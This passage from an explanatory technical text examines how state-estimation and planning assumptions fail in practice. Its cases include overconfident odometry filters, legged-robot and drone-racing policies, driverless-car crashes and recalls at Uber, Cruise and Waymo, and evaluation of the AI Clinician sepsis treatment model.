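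According to *Affine EKF* (2024), simulations by Bailey and colleagues later confirmed that the inconsistency eventually appears, and that approximating the curves more accurately does not fundamentally prevent it. Filters for legged robots and for navigation with cameras and motion sensors have the same problem. A better choice of coordinates can remove it. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) describes a slightly modified filter that outperformed, in simulation, even an idealized standard filter that linearizes at the robot's true position.

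Current systems have a larger source of overconfidence. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, 2026) tested four filters that estimate a vehicle's movement from laser scans, using 67 recorded tracks. Twelve tracks came from places with plenty of distinctive features, and 55 came from places chosen to be difficult. The filters reported variances that were two to seven orders of magnitude too small.

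On the easy tracks, three of the four filters typically had an average error of less than 0.3 metres. Each filter also outputs a region that should contain the true position 90 per cent of the time, but on nearly every track the true position was never inside it. An engineer who looked only at the position error would have missed this failure.

The cause is an assumption that measurement errors are independent. A filter called Fast-LIO2 matches about 5,700 laser points per scan to its map, and it assumes that each point has a separate random error of about 3 centimetres. If this were true, averaging the errors would give the position to within 0.7 millimetres in each direction. The true accuracy on one track was 6 centimetres, more than 80 times worse.

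Many of the errors are shared by every point in a scan. If the laser is slightly misaligned, its clock is slightly off, or the map has drifted, all the points shift together, and averaging more of them does not remove the error. The filter wrongly treats thousands of these points as independent, just as the cart did with its two pictures past one parked van. To match its true error on that track, Fast-LIO2 would have to treat each scan as only one or two independent points.

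Rønning and colleagues ruled out gradual linearization error as the main cause, because the filters already greatly underestimated their uncertainty after a single update. They also tried to correct Fast-LIO2 by allowing for a displacement shared by all the points in a scan. This worked only when they assumed a displacement of 1.1 metres, but the displacement in the data was about 4 millimetres. They concluded that most of the missing uncertainty is in the map, which the filters treat as exact.

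The most extreme failure came in an urban tunnel, where a filter reported an uncertainty of centimetres while its position estimate was off by kilometres. The reported uncertainty depends on the filter's settings and the number of matched points, and a poor match between the scan and the map does not increase it. A vehicle that slows down when the reported uncertainty is high would therefore not slow down in that tunnel. Rønning and colleagues worked from recordings, so they did not measure how often such errors lead to accidents.

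Engineers can detect much of this overconfidence without knowing the true position. Suppose two filters disagree by 2 centimetres, while one reports an uncertainty of 1 millimetre and the other 2 millimetres. If both uncertainties were correct and the errors were independent, the filters would typically differ by about 2.2 millimetres. A persistent gap nine times as large means at least one filter is overconfident. When Rønning and colleagues compared pairs of filters this way on the easy tracks, the reported variances were too small by a factor of at least 180 to 330.

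In *The SLAM Confidence Trap*, Sansoni and Tosetti (2026) argue that the problem persists because benchmarks score only position error. Computing power does not seem to be the main reason. They point to iSAM, a mapping method that could calculate exact uncertainties on demand while a robot was running, and argue that the field neglected this ability because it didn't improve benchmark scores. Their evidence, a history of the field and a count of terms used in publications, fits this explanation but does not prove it.

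### Walking robots with a fully informed teacher

A walking robot's cameras and lasers cannot reliably measure how slippery or soft the ground is, and snow or tall grass can hide the ground's shape. The robot can infer some of this from how its legs move, because a foot that slides or sinks moves differently from one on firm ground. A policy needs a memory of recent movements to use this information.

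Training such a policy directly by trial and error is slow and difficult. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes the common solution, *privileged learning*, also known as teacher-student training. Engineers first train a teacher policy in a simulator that gives it the full state. They then train a student policy to imitate the teacher using only the sensors the real robot has.

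*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) used this method for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that walked without cameras or lasers. The simulator gave the teacher the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, the forces on the feet and any outside pushes. Because the teacher had complete information, the researchers could treat its task as an MDP and use a standard algorithm.

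The student's only input was a two-second history of the robot's joint and motion sensor readings. It learned to reproduce the teacher's actions and its internal summary of the terrain. To reproduce the summary, the student had to infer the terrain from how the robot's legs had been moving.

During this stage the student controlled the simulated robot, and the teacher supplied the right action for each situation the student got into. These situations included trapped feet, because a student that can't see a step will sometimes catch a foot on it, whereas the teacher would usually lift the foot in time. The real robot used what the student had learned: after a front foot hit a step of 16.8 centimetres, it lifted that foot to 22.5 centimetres on its next attempt, compared with about 13 on flat ground.

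The researchers also trained a separate network to reconstruct the terrain from the student's internal signals. After a foot hit a step, the reconstructed ground in front of the robot became higher and more uncertain. The student had therefore learned something similar to a belief, although nobody had programmed it to update one.

They also randomized the simulator by varying friction, pushing the robot and adding sensor noise, so that the real world would resemble one more variation. Lee and colleagues found that without the teacher and the memory, randomization and an accurate motor model were not enough for rough terrain.

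They tested both additions in simulation, with 100 trials for each test. Extending the memory from 0.02 to 2 seconds made little difference on smooth slopes, but it allowed the robot to climb higher steps. Policies with short memories failed most often when the hind legs reached the step, by which time they no longer had a record of the front legs touching it. When a sideways force pushed the robot for five seconds, it strayed 35.5 per cent less with two seconds of memory than with 0.02 seconds.

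Removing the teacher reduced performance more. When the researchers trained a policy with 0.4 seconds of memory directly by reinforcement learning, it could not walk on a slope or climb a step. The same network worked when it learned from the teacher. Full observability was a temporary aid for training a policy to act in a partly hidden world. The motive was computational, since direct training did not succeed within a reasonable time.

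On the physical robot, Lee and colleagues compared the student with an older, hand-designed controller. The student performed much better, but the two differ in many ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of memory. On moss, the student averaged 0.45 metres per second and the older controller 0.20. In the forest, the older controller often failed on loose branches, mud and thick vegetation, while the student never did. With an added load of 10 kilograms, which the simulator had never included, the student could still climb steps of up to 13.4 centimetres, but the older controller could not climb any.

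The student policy had trained only on rigid ground. Simulators of the time could not represent mud, snow or running water well, so only a physical test could show whether the policy would work on them. It did, so the simplified simulator was good enough in this case.

The student also controlled two robots at the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in underground spaces, and completed four 60-minute missions without a failure. These missions are strong evidence that the controller is useful in practice, but they provide only weak evidence about rare failures. If failures occur at a constant rate, a controller that fails every 80 minutes on average has about a 5 per cent chance of completing four hours without one.

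The robot's history covers only what its body has already touched. Lee and colleagues write that if someone commands the robot to walk off a cliff, "it will". *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) adds cameras or lasers to reduce this problem. A recurrent network combines readings from the body's sensors and the external ones. It learns in simulation, where the external readings may be incomplete, biased or noisy. The robot walks faster when it can see the ground ahead, and it relies on its body's sensors when the external ones are unreliable.

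*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) divides the policy into two parts. An adaptation module uses the robot's recent movements to estimate hidden conditions, and a base policy chooses actions that suit them. Because the robot keeps updating the estimate as it walks, it can cope with changes in the terrain or its load. The small four-legged robot never failed in trials on sand, mud, hiking trails and tall grass. It succeeded in 80 per cent of trials on piles of cement and pebbles and in 70 per cent when walking down stairs on a trail. The researchers did not adjust the policy after training it in simulation.

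The more recent *SleepWalking* (2026) notes that imitation may restrict the student to the information and behaviour that the teacher represents, and that the separate stages complicate training. For example, a robot on a frozen pond might do best to test the ice with one foot before putting weight on it, but a teacher that already knows how thick the ice is has no reason to do so. Cassandra and colleagues pointed out the same weakness in planning methods that assume all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. For walking without vision, *SleepWalking* proposes training the final policy end to end and using the simulator's hidden information to shape what the policy represents internally.

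### Racing drones

Drone racing leaves much less room for error than walking. Pilots steer small aircraft through a series of gates using video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) presents Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions on a physical course.

Swift used an onboard camera and motion sensors. One neural network found the gates in the camera image, and a Kalman filter combined these detections with the drone's estimated movement. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, turned the result into flight commands.

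The simulator did not match the real drone exactly, so the researchers recorded real flights while an external camera system tracked the drone's true position. They measured how far Swift's position estimates were from the true position and how far the drone's motion differed from the simulator's predictions. They then added both errors to the simulator and continued the training. These measurements had to come from real flights because the simulator contains no information about its own errors.

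Swift won 15 of its 25 races and had a winning record against each of the three champions. A drone with an even chance in every race would win at least 15 of 25 about 21 per cent of the time, so the results show that Swift could compete with champions but not that it was better than them. Swift lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower.

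The researchers got these results under favourable conditions. They knew the course layout and trained the policy on it. Swift's vision system also depended on the surroundings looking the same as when the researchers collected the training data, which is a stationarity assumption. Before anyone had tested its effect, Kaufmann and colleagues warned that the system could fail if the lighting changed, a change that human pilots handle well.

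Swift also wasn't trained to recover from a crash. Human pilots can sometimes hit a gate at full speed and keep flying if the drone still works. A collision leaves the drone at positions and speeds that a policy trained on clean laps has rarely encountered. Swift aimed for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind, while a human with a clear lead can slow down and take fewer risks.

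Later drones needed fewer of these conditions. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human pilots at the international A2RL Drone Championship in Abu Dhabi. DroneXL's *TU Delft’s AI-Powered Drone Outpaces Human Champions in Historic A2RL Victory* (2025) reports that the drone beat three former league champions, used a single forward-facing camera and reached 95.8 kilometres an hour. *On Your Own* (2026) describes another system that matched professional pilots, including in an arena without external tracking equipment.

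Minchan Kim, the human world champion, won the next championship match in January 2026 against a drone from TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The best-of-nine match was tied at four wins each before the last race. In that race, DroneDJ (2026) reports, Kim was ahead when the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. The same team had set the event's fastest autonomous lap, which tbreak's *Man vs Machine* gives as 12.032 seconds, but a fastest lap measures a drone's best performance, and a single collision can decide a match.

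The championship also included races between several autonomous drones, which had to avoid each other. DroneLife (2026) reports that the Delft team won the main event. Training a policy to fly the course alone does not teach it to account for other drones. Opponents had already been involved in four of Swift's ten losses.

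## Driverless-car accidents and recalls

A driverless car records what its sensors detected, how its software interpreted the readings and what the car did next. After a crash, investigators can use this log to trace a wrong action to a wrong interpretation. They can sometimes also replay the recorded sensor data through altered software. This is the closest they can get to changing one assumption while keeping everything else the same. But most crashes have several causes, and investigators emphasize the ones that someone can fix before the next crash.

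Driving software typically detects objects, classifies them, predicts where they will go and plans a path around them. Engineers can write rules for each step or train a neural network to do it, so the cars described here need not be pure reinforcement learners. With either method, the planner relies on the predictions it receives.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and a technical companion, *Vehicle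 Automation Report*, reconstruct the crash from the car's log.

Uber's software sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". To predict the object's path, it combined a typical goal for that class with the object's *tracking history*, the record of where the object had been. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. Three rules in this design turned out to matter:

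- When an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions and predicted its path afresh.
- An object in the class "other" had no goal. The software assumed it was standing still and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could predict a crossing from the person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

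The woman was crossing from the left, about 108 metres ahead when the radar first detected her. The log shows how the software interpreted her from then on:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
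| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A single position is not enough to tell whether an object is moving, so the walking pedestrian appeared stationary each time the system changed her classification. The radar had estimated her speed at the first detection, but 0.4 seconds later the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, registered her as a new object with no tracking history.

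When the class stayed the same for long enough, the software combined several of her positions with the goal it assigned to a vehicle or a bicycle, which was to travel along the lane. She was walking across it. Both predictions placed her outside the car's path. At a typical walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers almost eight metres, or about two lanes, in 5.6 seconds.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her on the right. That plan would have worked if she had been standing still. At 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

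### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alert sounded at the start of it.

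If the danger remained, the software braked only when it could still prevent the collision without exceeding its braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because false alarms might cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

In Tempe, the suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

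Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. Stopping from 43 mph at the system's braking limit takes about 27 metres, even if the brakes reach full force at once. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching full force would have taken more than a second. If the car had braked immediately within both limits, it would therefore still have hit at more than 30 mph. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast, and with that setting the same calculation gives an impact speed of 20 to 25 mph.

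Suppressing the brakes removed a chance to lessen the impact, but by then the car had already lost most of its stopping time because of wrong predictions. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and could have stopped by braking at about 2.7 metres per second squared, well below Uber's threshold for an emergency.

### Did a false assumption cause the death?

According to the NTSB, the software predicted the woman's path wrongly because it never classified her as a pedestrian and because it discarded an object's history whenever the object's class changed.

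The NTSB does not describe this as a violation of the Markov property, but that is a small inference. After each change of class, the software predicted her next position from only her current position and class, although her earlier positions would have improved the prediction. Mysore deliberately created the same problem by hiding the velocities in CartPole, and a policy without memory could then no longer balance the pole.

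The software also acted as if its latest classification were certain. It could instead have kept a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the possible classes, with for example 40 per cent on "vehicle" and 30 per cent each on "bicycle" and "pedestrian", and a single position history shared by all three. That history would have shown an object moving slowly across the lanes, which is normal for a person on foot and unusual for a car. The software could have used it to correct the classification as well as the predicted path.

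Computational difficulty does not explain the design. An object's position and velocity on a road come to four numbers, and Uber's software already kept the history of objects whose class stayed the same. The NTSB gives no reason why the software dropped the history of objects whose class changed. For "other" objects, the software lacked information. According to the NTSB, it assigned them no goal because if it could not identify an object, it could not predict where the object was heading either. The NTSB also found that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians.

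Uber later changed the software so that it kept all earlier positions when an object's class changed. Uber also ended the one-second suppression and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision. At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. The NTSB reports that this version classified the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross in front of the car, and would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

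The replay is good evidence that different software could have prevented the death with the same sensors. It does not isolate the effect of tracking history, because the new version had several other changes and also classified the woman correctly. A cleaner test would have replayed the data through the old software with only the history rule changed.

### The Board's probable cause

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because she was visually distracted by her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her last long glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or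 make it less severe.

The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of protection against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In a separate finding, the NTSB said that the software could not predict her path and that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from this limitation.

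The Volvo's own emergency brakes might also have saved her. Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the true chance of avoiding the crash was probably lower.

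Changing any one of the predictions, the operator's attention or the emergency brakes might have prevented the death. By that test all three were causes, including the software, even though the NTSB singled out the operator. Uber relied on the operator as the safeguard because it expected the software to fail sometimes.

Uber's test record gave little warning of the crash. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, they had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car. That record showed how the system handled ordinary traffic, but gave little evidence of how it would respond to someone crossing in the middle of a block at night.

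### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car swerved slightly to the right and braked hard, but still hit the person. It stopped, then drove off again to pull over out of traffic, with the person underneath.

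Cruise's software was supposed to make the car pull over after many types of collision and stay where it was after others. Here it classified the impact as a side collision and directed the car to pull over, which dragged the person on the ground about 20 feet (six metres). The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash, found that the person was largely outside the lidar's view and that the software was not tracking them.

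The person's position was hidden state, but a memory of the preceding seconds would have revealed a lot about it. If a pedestrian was in front of the car just before a collision and cannot be seen afterwards, they may well be under the car. The delivery cart has the same problem when a child walks behind a van and the road then looks empty.

The two responses also had very unequal consequences. Suppose blocking the lane carries a penalty of 1 and driving over a trapped person carries a penalty of 1,000. The car should then pull over only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 0.1 per cent. It is hard to see how a reasonable estimate could have been that low. Staying still would also have let the car pull over later, after someone had looked underneath.

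Cruise's filing documents the wrong classification and the resulting action. The claim that the software treated the classification as certain, or treated a person it could not detect as absent, is an inference. The hardness theorems don't help explain the error, because choosing between staying in place and pulling over takes almost no planning.

According to Cruise, its car would have stayed still on 2 October with the updated collision-detection software. Cruise changed only that subsystem, so this comparison is narrower than Uber's replay and supports the conclusion that the wrong classification caused the dragging. It does not show that the update gave the car a better estimate of hidden state, because a simple rule against moving after any collision with a pedestrian would have had the same effect. The update also does not address the first impact, which the human driver set off.

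Cruise estimated that its software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test fleet that drove a million miles would have a 90 to 99 per cent chance of never encountering the problem. Waymo's commercial driverless fleet was covering about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened an investigation into the company in October 2025. At that mileage, a fault as rare as Cruise's would cause a dangerous collision every five to 50 weeks.

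### Stopped school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs so many driverless cars that even rare errors happen regularly. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. In the incident that led to a federal investigation, a car steered around the front of a bus and passed close to children getting off.

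Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the error to an August 2025 update that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software had a feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, when the car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and should move on.

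None of the three assumptions fits this case well. The flashing lights and the stop arm were visible. The bus driver's intention was hidden, but the software estimated it. The estimate was wrong, and the software gave it more weight than the signal to stop, which should have taken precedence. To remedy this, Waymo changed the priority so that the car would stay stopped for the lights even if it seemed to be in the way.

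Non-stationarity inside the software may have contributed. Waymo writes that the feature for priority vehicles already existed but caused this behaviour only after the update. A plausible inference is that the feature worked only with the kind of predictions the old software made, and nobody noticed that the update had changed them.

Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November 2025. At two million miles a week, that is about one for every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a trial of 100,000 miles before the release would have had about an 8 per cent chance of producing one such event. Citations probably understate the problem, since the police do not see every violation. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) cites 19 incidents that the Austin school district alone had documented. Testers could have found the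 fault much faster by seeking out school buses, but only if they had suspected it.

Waymo installed the corrected software on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. The NTSB is investigating one in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update, and has not yet determined its cause. In November 2026, Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA had opened a formal query into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update.

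This shows that the fix did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update, and almost 51 weeks passed between the update and the query. Even if the update had cut weekly incidents by 80 per cent, slightly more than half of all the incidents would have happened after it. The fleet also grew during the year.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the public filing hides the total number of incidents and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. If the incidents also stopped in March, those after the update all happened within about four months of it. If most of the incidents fell in that period, the update would have reduced the weekly number by roughly half at most. NHTSA has not reached a conclusion about the remedy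 or the cause of the later incidents.

### Closed freeway lanes

Road construction is a better example of a changing world. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo says the cars entered these zones because their software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

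A car that treats a closed lane as open behaves as if the rules of the road had stayed fixed. In its filing, Waymo documents the failure to recognize the zones but does not attribute it to an outdated map or model, so the link to stationarity is an inference. Under the explanation based on priorities, a car may recognize a closed lane and still enter it because its software rates another hazard as worse, and correcting the stationarity assumption would not fix that.

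The Phoenix closures were also planned in advance, so the software could have used different rules for those places and times. The cars either lacked information about the closures or did not use it properly, and more computing power would not have supplied it. Waymo's remedy included better ways to identify planned construction in advance.

Another part made the car slow down when it detected that it may be in a construction zone, so the car no longer had to be sure before becoming more careful. Waymo had updated every affected car by 29 June.

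Despite the improvement, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. By the end of the month, its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, which limits where they can drive but does not correct the software. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

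These events came in clusters, with five in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another and three on 9 November. Every car in a fleet runs similar software, so if one car misreads a closure, the next probably will too. Human drivers might also follow each other into a badly marked lane, but they differ more in experience and attention. The seven cars in the Bay Area therefore provide much less evidence about how often the software fails than seven independent cases would, just as a second picture of the same parked van gave the cart no new information.

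### A hidden police officer

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day in November 2026, and this one most resembles the cart's crossing. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

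An officer's instruction to stop still applies when a truck passes in front of the officer. The software seems to have treated the loss of the signal as the end of the instruction. If so, neither full observability nor the Markov property held, because the current view did not show the officer and the earlier view still mattered. The obstruction is documented, but the published explanation does not describe how the software represented the instruction.

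If this reading is correct, the car could have prevented the error with one bit of memory recording that an officer had told it to stop. The difficult part is deciding when to clear that bit, because the officer might wave the car on while hidden, or leave. This problem is still small compared with the clause game in the hardness proofs. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

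### Flood water and a child behind a parked car

In another case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in anyway.

The car did not treat the road as clear, but it could not detect the water's depth, and it slowed down instead of stopping. This was a poor compromise. Slowing down was sensible if the water was shallow, but if it was deep, the car would still drive into it and might lose control. Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated rover failed in a similar way when it planned for average terrain instead of considering each possible terrain separately. It is unknown whether Waymo's software averaged over the possibilities, and it may just have lacked a rule for stopping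 on faster roads.

Waymo immediately responded by keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. According to the filing, which covers 3,791 cars, Waymo was still developing a final remedy.

The accident most directly relevant to hidden pedestrians happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. According to NHTSA, this happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

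The SUV hid the child from the car's sensors, but the software may still have allowed for someone behind it. The car may have slowed because of the school, the other children and the blocked view, and still have been unable to stop in time. Its log should record its speed before the child appeared and whether the software had allowed for a hidden person. Investigators could then replay the approach with a higher estimated probability of a hidden child and see whether the car would have stopped in time.

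### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Investigations and recalls focus on failures, so they cannot show how safe a fleet is overall. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes Waymo as saying it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a reduction of about 92 per cent. Rivers reports that in September 2026 Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes of all kinds at 95 per cent.

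Such comparisons depend on finding human drivers who cover similar roads at similar times, and counting their crashes in the same way. But the difference here is twelvefold, so even if the benchmark put the human rate at twice its true value, Waymo's cars would still have one-sixth as many pedestrian injury crashes as human drivers.

A car can therefore fail because of a false assumption and still be safer than the average driver. People cannot see behind parked vans either, and they also get tired, drink and look at their phones. In Tempe, the human operator did not see a pedestrian for five seconds. The crash rates do not show that software with simplified models must be more dangerous than people.

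Crash rates leave out most of the behaviour that led to Waymo's recalls. The cars that passed school buses and entered closed lanes did not hit anyone, so these incidents added nothing to the crash rate. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo compared its record with how often human drivers pass buses illegally. That comparison is more relevant to this fault, but the filing gives neither Waymo's rate nor the human rate.

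Even a large fleet provides limited evidence about the most serious outcomes. If a certain kind of accident has not happened in 100 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as three per 100 million miles, because at that rate there is a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025.

An average over all those miles also covers many versions of the software, so it predicts future crashes only if new versions are about as safe as old ones. This is an assumption of stationarity. Waymo released the update that caused the school-bus fault in August 2025, a month after its fleet passed 100 million miles. No analysis of those miles could have revealed the fault, because no car had yet driven with the new software.

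## Learning sepsis treatment from hospital records

Hospital records are harder to learn from than sensor data from a car crash. Engineers can run the sensor data through new software to see what the car would have done, but nobody can go back and try a different treatment on a patient. The records show only how patients fared under the treatment their doctors chose. Researchers who train a program on these records have to judge its advice without testing it on anyone.

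*Sepsis* is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Two of the main treatments in intensive care are intravenous fluids, which add to blood volume, and *vasopressors*, which raise blood pressure by constricting the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can do harm, and doctors vary widely in how they use them. The best-known attempt to learn treatment from hospital records is the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of both. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018).

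### From patient records to an MDP

The developers started with 17,083 intensive-care admissions from one Boston teaching hospital, in a database that covers 2001 to 2012. They turned the records into an MDP in five steps:

1. They cut up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps. Within a step, they averaged measurements such as heart rate and added up others such as urine output.
2. They described each step by 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments received. A clustering algorithm then sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar ones, and each group became a state. Death and discharge were two further states.
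3. They divided fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. They set the reward at +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99.
5. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

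A standard algorithm then found the best action for every state.

The model was limited more by data than by computation. One pass of value iteration over 750 states and 25 actions takes about 14 million multiplications, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. The developers acknowledged that the records show only part of a patient's condition and that a POMDP could have represented this. They limited the number of states because, with more, many states would have had very few patients, and they wrote that adding other treatments would have required much more data. The 13,666 admissions they used for training contain roughly 190,000 four-hour steps, an average of about ten for each of the 18,750 combinations of state and action.

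### The claimed result

The developers tested the AI Clinician's policy on a second database, with 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States. They estimated the policy's value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' policy. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and would have received them 30 per cent of the time under its advice.

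Converting these values into deaths shows how large the claim is. In the second database, 16.4 per cent of patients died in hospital. If a stay lasts 14 steps, as it did on average in Boston, discounting shrinks the final reward from 100 to about 87. That mortality then gives a value of about 58, close to the doctors' 56.9. A value of 84.5 would mean that fewer than 2 per cent of patients die, so better doses of two treatments would have to prevent about nine deaths in ten. The meaning of the estimate depends on which patients it comes from, because for stays of only four steps, 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 6 per cent.

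### Estimating a policy nobody has tried

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the value of one policy from data gathered under another. The AI Clinician's developers used a form of *importance weighting*, which gives each patient's outcome more weight the better the treatment matched the new policy:

> weight = product over all steps of [ new policy's probability of the action taken ÷ doctors' probability of that action ]

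Suppose doctors choose between two treatments by coin flip, and the new policy always recommends the first. A patient's weight doubles each time the doctor chose the first treatment and drops to zero if the doctor ever chose the second. Among 1,024 patients with three decisions each, about 128 received the first treatment every time, and each has a weight of 8. With ten decisions each, only about one patient did, with a weight of 1,024, so the estimate depends entirely on whether that patient lived.

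The developers reduced this problem by dividing by the total of the weights and by softening the policy. They assumed that the policy would choose its preferred action 99 per cent of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1 per cent, so no patient's weight is exactly zero. But if the policy splits that 1 per cent evenly, one disagreement still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than an agreement would.

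A standard measure of the damage is the *effective sample size*, which Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, define as:

> effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

If nine patients have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 91, the ten are worth 10,000/8,290, or 1.2 patients.

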